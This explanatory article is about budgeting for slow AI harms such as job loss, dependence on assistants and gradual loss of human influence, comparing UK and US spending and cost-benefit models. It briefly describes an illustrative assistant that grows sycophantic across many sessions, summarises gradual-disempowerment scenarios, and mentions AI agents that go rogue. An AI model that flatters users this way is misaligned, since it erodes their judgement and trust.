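# Budgeting for safety measures against slow AI harms of uncertain timing

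## Slow AI harms and what is spent on them now

Some artificial intelligence (AI) hazards would strike on a particular day, such as the release of an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack on a power grid. Others would build up over years. People might lose work to machines, come to rely on AI systems for judgement, and gradually lose their say over the institutions that govern them. Governments and AI developers can spend money now to prevent, monitor or reduce this gradual damage, but nobody knows when it will come. Budgeting for it means deciding how much to spend, when, and who pays. The main proposals are to spend in proportion to the expected damage, to wait and learn more first, to build protection in stages as flood defence programmes do, and to make developers set aside a fixed share of their spending.

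### What makes a harm slow

A slow harm is damage that accumulates over years through many small changes, with no single event that marks its arrival. Three properties matter for budgeting. First, informed people think the harm is probable, so a planner cannot treat it as a remote catastrophe, though some of these judgements are shakier than others. Second, the damage is gradual, so each month's addition looks tolerable. Third, even people who agree that the harm is coming do not know when.

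Lost work is the clearest example of a slow AI harm. If ten thousand employers each leave three junior posts unfilled, they change a labour market, even though no single employer's decision is newsworthy.

Dependence on AI systems is harder to see. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant picks up which explanations the person accepts and supplies more of them, until the person finds it hard to consider other readings of the quarrel. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. Li and colleagues use the case to illustrate a risk and say that it is not evidence of how every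 system behaves.

Their evidence comes from social media. One study they cite found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. Another found that the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest, so a population average could hide a group that was doing badly. They also cite work in which users of AI companions reported feeling briefly less lonely. These findings make a mechanism plausible, but a finance ministry can't use them to estimate the size of the harm, or even to say with confidence whether a given user is harmed or helped.

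Li and colleagues call it "trajectory neglect" when safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents, and so underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. An investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record. To measure that loss, a researcher must first choose an outcome, a baseline and a duration, and proving that an AI system caused it is harder still. Li and colleagues do not rank accumulating harms above catastrophic ones. Their complaint is that accumulating harms get too little attention, because a team can reproduce and assign a failure that has a clear record, but a concern that takes years to observe may never enter the same workflow.

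### Gradual loss of influence, and a critic

The most far-reaching slow harm in the literature is the loss of human influence over institutions. Kasirzadeh (2025) and Kulveit et al. (2025) give the best-known accounts, and Jedlička (2026) summarises both in *Why do we need social singularity* before attacking them.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI systems cause many lower-severity harms that slowly combine and weaken economic and political systems until those systems can no longer absorb a shock, and society collapses irreversibly. She contrasts this with "decisive" scenarios, in which an abrupt event brings disaster. She groups the harms under the acronym MISTER: manipulation by AI assistants and agents, insecurity (digital, biological and epistemic), surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

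Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose control of one domain after another, without any collapse, as AI systems overtake human experts in each. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then takes over economic decisions. In culture, large amounts of AI-generated content change how ideas spread and may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, a bureaucracy run by AI works effectively but leaves little room for democratic participation. Institutions gradually stop serving human interests, and by then people can no longer correct them.

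Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, credits both accounts with bringing economics, culture and politics into a debate that used to be mostly about technology. But he objects that the people in them hardly react. Both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Workers do not organise, voters do not revolt, and nobody reinterprets what is happening and changes course. He finds the same gap in Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025), who model an AI that improves itself without limit and admit that their model assumes no outside disruption beyond scarce resources. He contrasts this with the historian Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people may decline to walk through. He also cites bank runs, in which depositors' belief that a bank will fail is enough to make it fail. How societies respond to AI will likewise depend on what people believe about it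 as well as on what it does.

Jedlička describes his historical cases as heuristic, and they cannot show how strong the resistance will be. The criticism still matters for a budget because, if people push back, the chance of a slow harm in any given year is not constant. It changes with public opinion and policy, including whatever the budget itself buys. Jedlička does not conclude that less should be spent because society may correct itself without help. He expects major conflict to accompany the spread of AI and thinks the worst disruption may come from people's anticipation of advanced AI, before the technology arrives. He calls such a break in social dynamics a "social singularity". On that view, the harm may come sooner and more suddenly than the gradual accounts suggest.

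### Five terms and one example

Suppose, using invented numbers, a government fears AI will reduce office work in one region. Nothing marks the start of a slow harm, so officials have to define one. They choose the first year in which clerical employment falls 10% below today's level. They estimate a 5% chance of crossing that threshold in any year, if the region hasn't already crossed it. This yearly chance is the *arrival rate*. If it stays at 5%, the chance of a crossing within ten years is about 40%.

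Officials estimate that a crossing would cause £1 billion in losses, counted in the year it happens. The *expected loss* (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) is about £400 million over ten years.

A pound lost in ten years does not weigh as much in public accounts as a pound lost now. The *present value* of a future sum is what officials count it as worth today, and the yearly percentage by which they mark it down is the discount rate. At 3% a year, a loss of £1 billion ten years away counts as £744 million. To value the whole hazard, with no ten-year limit, officials take every future year, multiply the loss by the chance that the crossing falls in that year, mark the result down, and add everything up. With a constant arrival rate the sum collapses to a short formula:

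present value = loss × arrival rate ÷ (arrival rate + discount rate)

Here that is £1 billion × 5 ÷ (5 + 3), or £625 million.

Now suppose that a retraining service would prevent the loss entirely but would take four years to set up (its *lead time*). The region has about a 19% chance of crossing the line before the service opens, so a decision today can save at most £452 million of the £625 million. Each further year of delay reduces that figure by roughly £35 million, and officials have to weigh this against whatever they might learn, or save, by waiting.

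*Irreversibility*, meaning that a harm or cost cannot be undone once incurred, matters for the remaining £173 million. Part of that money would be recovered if displaced clerks could return to comparable work when the service finally opened, but none of it would be if they had retired early by then and employers had scrapped the junior posts through which people used to enter the trade.

Real slow harms are harder to model than this one. Nobody has a defensible estimate of the arrival rate for the loss of human influence over institutions, and if Jedlička is right, that rate would change over time anyway.

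### What the money can buy

A safety measure is anything someone buys to prevent, limit or adapt to a harm. *Prevention* lowers the harm's arrival rate or the size of the loss. *Monitoring* lets officials see how near the line is. It lowers neither the arrival rate nor the loss by itself, but a measure with a long lead time may be useless without that warning. *Adaptation* makes a harm easier to live with once it has begun; the retraining service would count as adaptation if it opened after the crossing. *Reserves* are money, staff or powers that an institution keeps back for needs it cannot yet specify.

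Some preventive measures are available only to developers. The company that trains an assistant decides how much to reward it for agreeing with users and whether it remembers earlier sessions. Developers also hold the conversation records. Li and colleagues call for monitoring that follows people across many sessions, whereas ordinary tests score single replies. Such monitoring needs the developers' cooperation, but their logs are not enough, because they do not record how a user interpreted the advice or who else the user was listening to. How much of their own budgets developers should spend on safety is a separate dispute.

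Governments pay for most of the rest: labour statistics, retraining, unemployment benefit, emergency funds, and the public bodies that test AI models. Testing models is monitoring, and it becomes prevention when a developer fixes the problems testers find.

### What the United Kingdom spends

The UK Budget of 28 October 2026 funded work on sudden and slow hazards in a single package, which allows an unusually direct comparison. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a finance ministry release from four days earlier, lists the sums. The AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before their release, receives an additional £120 million. A new National AI Biosecurity Initiative receives £165 million, with £100 million to build a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures.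 OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the laboratory in kind, with up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. Two cyber defence projects receive £60 million and £70 million.

Spending on slow harms includes an additional £23 million for the AI Economics Institute. HM Treasury and DSIT's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a joint unit of the Treasury and the science department that will gather data on AI adoption and study its effects on particular sectors, occupations and groups of workers. This work counts as monitoring of a single slow harm, lost work.

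These sums are hard to compare. The £23 million covers three years, or about £7.7 million a year, but HM Treasury gave no period for the £120 million or the £165 million. It also promised £10 million a year for understanding how AI will reshape jobs and industry, without saying whether that includes the £23 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* had already reported in 2025 that the AI Security Institute would get £240 million of a £2 billion settlement for AI, which according to Highways Magazine runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread evenly over those four years, the £240 million is £60 million a year, not counting the new award.

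| Recipient | Sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025 settlement | £240m | four years | £60m |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 addition | £120m | not stated | unknown |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | not stated | unknown |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | not stated | unknown |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70m | not stated | unknown |
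| AI Economics Institute, 2026 addition | £23m | three years | £7.7m |

*Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, puts the four new security items at £415 million in total, about 18 times the £23 million. The yearly ratio is also about 18 to 1 if the security money, like the £23 million, runs for three years, but it falls to about 11 to 1 if the money has to last five. Professional Security (2026) reports a further £40 million in the Budget for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Including it would raise the ratio slightly.

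How the items are classified matters more than the missing dates. The AI Security Institute studies the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI, and some of what it learns will bear on slow harms. Counting its entire £120 million as slow-harm spending would be far too generous, but doing so gives a lower bound of about 2 to 1 on the ratio of spending on sudden hazards (£295 million) to spending on slow ones (£143 million). Another £30 million goes to local AI partnerships, and part of that pays for adaptation, such as providing workers with AI skills. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes digital and biological insecurity among the strains that she thinks will wear societies down, so a biosecurity laboratory may also provide some protection against a slow collapse.

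Large public programmes also support people who lose work, whatever the cause, but neither this package nor any other AI budget counts them. They include unemployment benefit, adult education and state pensions. The 18 to 1 ratio therefore covers only new money that the government has labelled as AI spending, and is a poor guide to how well protected a displaced clerk would be. A small sum does not prove neglect either, because collecting statistics costs less than building a laboratory.

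### What the United States spends

The closest American counterpart to the AI Security Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Published figures for its budget vary, mostly for mundane reasons.

The explanatory statement accompanying the fiscal year 2026 appropriation allotted CAISI "up to $10,000,000", as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same $10 million for 2026 and for each of the two years before. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests $27 million, an increase of $16 million over a base of $11 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, repeats the $27 million. But *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides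 that NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) presented in June, shows CAISI's budget growing from $11 million to $28 million.

The extra million is probably an inflation adjustment. NIST added $0.947 million to its whole AI line to keep pace with costs, which would turn a $10 million base into roughly $11 million. The slides then add the full $17 million increase in the AI line. That increase already includes the adjustment, so the slides appear to count it twice. If so, CAISI has about $10 million a year now and would have $27 million if Congress agreed.

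Congress has not agreed yet. The federal government is operating until 11 December 2026 on a continuing resolution, a stopgap that extends earlier funding, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). A separate bill would give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told the July hearing that CAISI really needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop, though he had withdrawn an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what CAISI would require. The same month, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's.

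Nearly all of the requested increase would go to sudden hazards or general testing. NIST assigns $11 million to rapid tests of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats, and $5 million to research and published evaluations of leading models. It names cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats as subjects, and expects the extra money to double the number of reports CAISI publishes in 2027, from four to eight. Employment is not among the purposes of the increase, which is unsurprising because NIST works on measurement and technical standards. Calculating a ratio like the British one would also require figures from the American labour agencies.

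No ratio can be calculated for the other two slow harms in either country, because HM Treasury announced no separate sum for dependence on AI systems or for the loss of human influence over institutions, and NIST requested none for CAISI.

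## The case for spending in proportion to the expected loss

Whether $10 million a year for CAISI is too little depends on how much damage the money could avert. The usual test is cost-benefit analysis, in which officials estimate how much a measure would reduce the expected loss from a harm and fund it if that reduction exceeds the cost. If money works equally well against two hazards, the one with the larger expected loss gets the larger budget.

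Economists and philosophers who have applied this method to advanced AI mostly conclude that governments should spend far more than they do. Their calculations concern catastrophes that kill people, so the reasoning applies to slow harms only after some substitutions. The best-known set of results also appears to contain an arithmetic error.

### The price of a small risk of death

To compare lives with money, a government needs a price, and American agencies take theirs from the public's own choices. They ask people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk of dying, or they look at how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work. Suppose 10,000 people would each give $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death this year. Together they would give $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department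 of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

The figure applies to small changes in risk spread over many people. It is also the most a government should pay to prevent one expected death, and preventing one may cost far less.

For the average American, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from this sum and compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He grants that the pandemic was short and that few people think the 4% was exactly right, but argues that societies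 do make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size.

### A package that passes the ordinary test

Shulman and Thornley apply the official price to measures that the United States could fund for ten years, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. They put the total cost below $400 billion, of which the AI research might take up to $10 billion.

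They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the coming century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) to get a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. At that rate, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They assume that the package would lower the ten-year risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

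A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays every cost at the start and gets every benefit only after ten years, and they discount the benefits at 7% a year, the higher of the two rates that federal guidance prescribes. The benefits are then worth $646 billion, against a cost of $400 billion. On the assumptions they find more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

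This tests the whole package, of which AI research is a small part. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion spent on AI research would repay its cost if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

The calculation counts only American lives and gives no special weight to future generations. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive now, and the package passes the cost-benefit test on their benefits alone. Shulman and Thornley think this matters politically. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent a vast number of future lives. A government that acted on this view would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for these reductions,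 and would lose most of its voters. Cost-benefit analysis ties the budget to what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety, and American agencies have had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

They add that the more modest policy would give up little safety. The most promising measures pass the ordinary test anyway, and further measures would partly address the same risks. Suppose safer research practices would halve the chance that an engineered pathogen starts an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. The second measure the government buys would then remove only half as much risk as it would have alone.

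The democratic argument fits lost work and dependence on AI systems well, because both would fall largely on people who can already vote.

### How large the whole budget should be

A package can pass this test and still be too small. Jones therefore asks how much a society should spend in total.

His model has one typical person, who divides an income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, ten years in the main version, a single event either kills everyone or does not, and spending on safety makes the event less likely. The person should keep moving money from consumption to safety until the last dollar does equal good in either use:

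u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

Here c is consumption, x is safety spending and δ is the risk of extinction. The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk that one more dollar of safety buys, and V is the value of life after the danger has passed, discounted to the present. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing both by c × u′(c) gives

x ÷ c = [−δ′(x) × x ÷ δ] × δ × [V ÷ (c × u′(c))]

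or, in words,

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

*Effectiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million divided by average American consumption of $56,000 gives about 180. Risk times the value of life is the expected loss, so the right budget is a fraction of the expected loss determined by effectiveness.

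For a minimum estimate, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk over the next two decades:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

He concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

His full calibration replaces the constant effectiveness with a curve of diminishing returns. The starting risk is again 1%. Spending can remove at most half of it, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the danger is 20 years away, the best budget falls to 10.2% a year because the spending is spread over more years. Halving the starting risk lowers the budget to 8.3%. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%. More effective safety measures can lower the best budget because less spending is needed. If a year's GDP would remove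 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the budget falls to 12.5%.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%.

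The simulations give a best budget of zero when even the first dollar would buy too little safety to be worth spending. Jones's test for this multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best budget is zero. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.6 if the spending is a fifth as effective or the removable share is a fifth as large, and to 0.3 if the starting risk is 0.1%. Since the simulations draw the risk, the removable share and the effectiveness evenly from ranges that start at zero, many runs combine a small risk with weak safety measures.

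The 8.1% figure is the mean of the budgets that would be best if the government knew which run it was in. A real government must choose one budget without knowing this, and the best choice may differ from that mean.

### A mismatch of units

A larger problem with the baseline result is that the budget costs about four times the value of the lives it saves, so it cannot be the best one. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

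The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model treats ten years as a single period, so "consumption" in the spending rule means ten years' consumption. Jones enters the value of life as 180, which is its value in years of consumption, but in ten-year periods it is 18. With that change, the test number falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget in the baseline falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Most of the simulated runs would also give zero.

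The minimum estimate also shrinks when the spending is spread over ten years. Its inputs justify spending 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 a person, which is 1.8% of one year's consumption but 0.18% a year over ten years. The $1,000 figure also appears in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides by Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

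A result from information security supports the correction. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that the best protection budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, under broad assumptions about diminishing returns. The baseline expected loss is $100,000 a person, which would cap the budget at $37,000, whereas the $134,000 is more than the whole expected loss.

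There is still a case for spending more after the units are corrected, but it now depends on how large the risk is. A risk ten times larger exactly offsets the correction. At a 10% chance of extinction, the corrected model again gives 15.8% of GDP, and at 5% it gives 8.3%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Others put the risk far lower, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) observes that such work takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

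The smaller estimate is also large compared with current budgets. For 340 million Americans, $1,000 a person over ten years is $34 billion a year, thousands of times what CAISI receives. This estimate still holds after the correction, while the baseline estimate does not, because it assumes a constant effectiveness of 0.01, which makes the first dollars spent extremely productive, whereas on the baseline curve they achieve little.

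Jones has continued to defend spending large sums. In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, over $310 billion a year, even if the risk is only 1%, and mentioned a tax on AI chips as a way to fund it. Spending at that rate for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person, so it would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points to be worthwhile. On his baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points.

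### What people would pay to be rid of the danger

Growiec and Prettner (2026) arrive at much higher figures in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine that AI has taken over the main economic and political decisions and that the economy grows by 30% a year. They then compare a version of this future in which AI may kill everyone with one in which it is certainly safe, but people give up a fixed share of their consumption every year forever. The share that makes the two futures equally good is the most people should pay for safety.

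People should pay 87.5% of their consumption a year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, they should pay at least 10% under every combination of growth and discount rates that Growiec and Prettner tried. These results assume fairly low aversion to risk. With the higher aversion that most empirical studies find, people should give up almost everything, or not build the technology.

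These figures are higher than Jones's for several reasons. The payment is certain to remove the whole danger, so the calculation has no term for how well the spending works. Extinction would forfeit a future of extraordinary growth, which makes it a greater loss, and the 10% risk is ten times his baseline. The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption multiplies eightfold in about seven years. People who gave up seven-eighths of their consumption would by then be back where they started.

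A finance ministry cannot use 87.5% as a budget, because the figure is an upper limit on the value of complete safety, which no measure can guarantee. Growiec and Prettner link the result for low risks to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. But their two 1% chances apply once an AI takeover has happened, which makes the total risk in the calculation about 2%, some two hundred times his figure.

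### From one fatal event to a gradual loss

All these calculations estimate the loss from deaths. Lashkari asked about catastrophes that leave people alive, such as mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of fulfilment through work. Growiec and Prettner come closest to covering them. In one version of their model, the danger increases as the economy grows, and they list loss of agency, purpose and social ties among its sources, citing the accounts by Kulveit and Kasirzadeh. But their equations count only consumption and survival, so the model would show no loss for people who kept their incomes but lost all influence over their institutions, unless they died.

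The spending rule can still apply to slow harms if each term changes. The risk of extinction becomes the probability that the harm begins within the planning period, calculated from its arrival rate. The value of life becomes the sum of the average person's losses in each later year, discounted to the present. Effectiveness becomes the percentage by which the expected loss, not just the probability of harm, falls when spending rises by 1%, because adaptation can reduce a loss that prevention failed to stop.

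Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on a budget. A 1% chance of death is an expected loss of 1.8 years' consumption. A slow harm with a 40% chance of starting would have the same expected loss if it cost the average person four and a half years' consumption, about $250,000. Lost work is unlikely to cost the average person that much. If one person in ten lost two years' consumption, the average loss would be 0.2 years and the expected loss 0.08, less than a twentieth of the loss from the fatal risk. With an effectiveness of 0.01, that would still justify spending about $45 a person, or $15 billion across the United States. If the first dollars work as well as this assumes, slow harms can therefore deserve far more money than they now get, even if their budgets should be much smaller than those for extinction.

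Slow harms raise two problems that the models of extinction don't have. First, the losses fall unevenly, so one typical person can't represent everyone, as they can when everyone dies. When a firm replaces its clerks with AI, its owners and customers gain part of what the clerks lose, and a standard cost-benefit analysis subtracts that gain. The net loss may be small or even negative while the clerks suffer badly, so the result depends on whether officials give extra weight to the people who lose. Second, some of the losses are hard to value in money. Economists can observe how much extra pay people want for dangerous work, but no comparable market puts a price on a say in government. For losses that build up over decades, the result also depends heavily on the choice of discount rate.

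Some doubts about the value of a statistical life matter less for slow harms than for extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly against AI catastrophe, but questions whether people value the end of humanity as the sum of individual deaths. She roughly estimates that the $3 billion the United States has spent to protect itself from asteroids lowered each American's ten-year risk of death by about 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones. She suggests that the public may be bad at judging very small probabilities, in which case the low spending is a mistake and doesn't show what people want.

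She also notes that Europe spends about half as much per head on asteroid defence as the United States and that other countries spend almost nothing, since a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone. But a country that retrains its own clerks keeps most of the benefit, so it has less reason to leave this kind of protection to its neighbours. The ordinary test, based on what citizens would pay for benefits to themselves, also suits this kind of protection better.

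### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of money if something else would achieve more. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) makes this point against valuing a life at $10 million. Charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates aid programmes, save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. That is 2,000 times cheaper, and the result is far more certain.

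Part of the reply is that the comparison sets the most the American government should pay to save a life, $10 million, against what the charities actually spend. AI safety might save lives for much less than $10 million. Shulman and Thornley's proposed package would cost about $2.2 million for each American life saved, on their cautious estimate of its effect, or about $80,000 per life counting everyone in the world. The AI research alone would match the charities' cost per life if its $10 billion lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. That is a much larger reduction than the 1 in 65,000 needed to satisfy an American agency, though an optimist about the research could think it achievable.

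The reply also depends on who is spending. A donor who can give anywhere should take the $5,000 figure seriously, at least until the charities run out of good ways to use more money, and would struggle to justify funding a retraining service for British clerks instead. Finance ministries spend the money of taxpayers who expect protection for themselves, so they usually choose between domestic programmes, not between retraining and malaria nets. Shulman and Thornley argue that their package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules do.

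The objection has some force even at home. If a ministry's total budget is fixed, a measure must pass the test and also do more good than the best alternative use of the money. A retraining service for workers displaced by AI, for example, has to compete for money with retraining for everyone else.

### Whether the money would work

Effectiveness is the weakest term in the rule because its values in these calculations are guesses. Nobody has measured what share of the risk of extinction would be removed by spending a year's GDP. Jones's simulations drew values from 0% to 99% of the removable risk, a range that includes spending that has no effect but excludes spending that increases the risk.

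Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* fears that a government that suddenly spent $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than if it had spent nothing, though much would depend on who made the decisions and how. Many people who work on AI risk already accuse others in the field of increasing the risk through badly planned interventions.

Shulman and Thornley would answer that the measures need only prevent a catastrophe in one world out of a thousand. But that threshold has to apply to the net effect. Spending that prevented a catastrophe in two worlds out of a thousand and caused one in a third would just meet it, while spending that caused as many catastrophes as it prevented would fail however little it cost. A better answer is that the objection applies to a sudden, large increase in funding. A government can start with a sum that competent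 people can use, and increase it as results come in.

The larger budgets would strain that capacity. In his discussion of the model, Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so a safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would have been roughly sixteen times that investment. He also doubted that safety spending can be separated from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies build AI.

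For some slow harms, officials can replace the guess with evidence. A labour ministry can offer retraining in some towns before others and compare how many displaced clerks find work. A developer can train an assistant to agree with users less readily and track how those users fare over months. No similar trial can show whether a measure prevents extinction, and one is hard to design for the loss of human influence over institutions, because a country undergoes that loss only once.

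Developers need good records as much as they need trials to estimate the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an organisation which cannot reconstruct what its AI agents did cannot estimate the harm they might do. It therefore cannot tell whether it is spending too much or too little on protection.

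## The case for waiting, learning and building general resilience

A government that commits a large sum to one forecast of a slow harm may waste most of it if the forecast is wrong. Some economists, lawyers and computer scientists therefore recommend delaying large commitments. Meanwhile, they would spend money on learning more, on public bodies that can act quickly, and on protection that is useful whatever AI does. A finance ministry could easily mistake this for advice to spend nothing.

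### What an open choice is worth

*Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, using the example of wild land that someone wants to develop. If the land stays wild this year, a developer can still build on it next year, but nobody can restore it after that. If people will soon know more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has a value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. This holds even for a planner who does not mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year, showing that a planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average will make irreversible decisions too often.

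Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to decide later with better information. It should therefore wait until the expected return exceeds the construction cost by enough to make up for that lost chance. Flood defence programmes use the same idea to decide when to raise a wall.

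Suppose, in invented units, that a safeguard costs 60 and would avert a loss of 200, but there is only a 40% chance that the harm is real. Building it now is worth

0.4 × 200 − 60 = 20

so it passes the ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose officials will soon learn whether the harm is real, and that waiting costs nothing. They would then build only if they needed to, and waiting is worth

0.4 × (200 − 60) = 56

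The gain of 36 is the 60 they might have wasted multiplied by the 60% chance of wasting it. This gain is also the most they should pay for a study that would settle the question today.

Waiting usually leads to some loss. If part of the 200 becomes unavoidable while officials wait, the safeguard can avert only the rest. If 50 becomes unavoidable, waiting is worth 36, which is still better than building now. At 90, waiting is worth 20, the same as building now. Beyond 90, officials should build at once, although they still have a 60% chance of wasting their money.

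In general, waiting is better as long as

chance the harm is unreal × sunk cost > chance it is real × loss locked in

Spending that cannot be recovered, or sunk cost, is a reason to wait, whereas irreversible harm is a reason to act sooner. If officials could recover 45 of the 60 by putting the staff and buildings to other uses, only 15 would be sunk, and waiting would be the worse choice once it locked in more than 22.5 of harm. A college that could teach other subjects if AI did not replace clerks is therefore worth opening sooner than a centre that could only retrain clerks.

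Whether waiting is better also depends on how likely the harm is to be real. If the probability is 70%, waiting stops being better once it locks in about 26 of harm. If it is 20%, building the safeguard now would lose 20 on average, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the option to build it later if the harm proves real is worth 28. Officials may therefore have good reason to preserve that option even when building now would be a mistake.

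The example leaves out changes in the safeguard's price or quality. Whether safety work gets cheaper with time is a separate dispute.

### Holding back the technology instead of the safeguard

AI adoption can also be hard to reverse once people depend on it, so the same reasoning can support holding back AI itself. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast a society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses. They call that outcome a disaster, and their examples include mass unemployment and disinformation that damages democracy. If a disaster occurs, some sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

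Their planner starts with a 20% belief that a disaster is on its way. If it is, it has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, so the arrival rate is 1% at the outset. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident. After twenty quiet years the 20% has fallen to about 8%, and after forty to about 3%. A sector should switch once

extra output now > arrival rate × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

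where the loss covers all later years, discounted to the present.

In their illustration, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Adoption should then take about 40 years and start very slowly. Under their formula, about 3% of sectors use the new technology after twenty years and nearly 30% after thirty.

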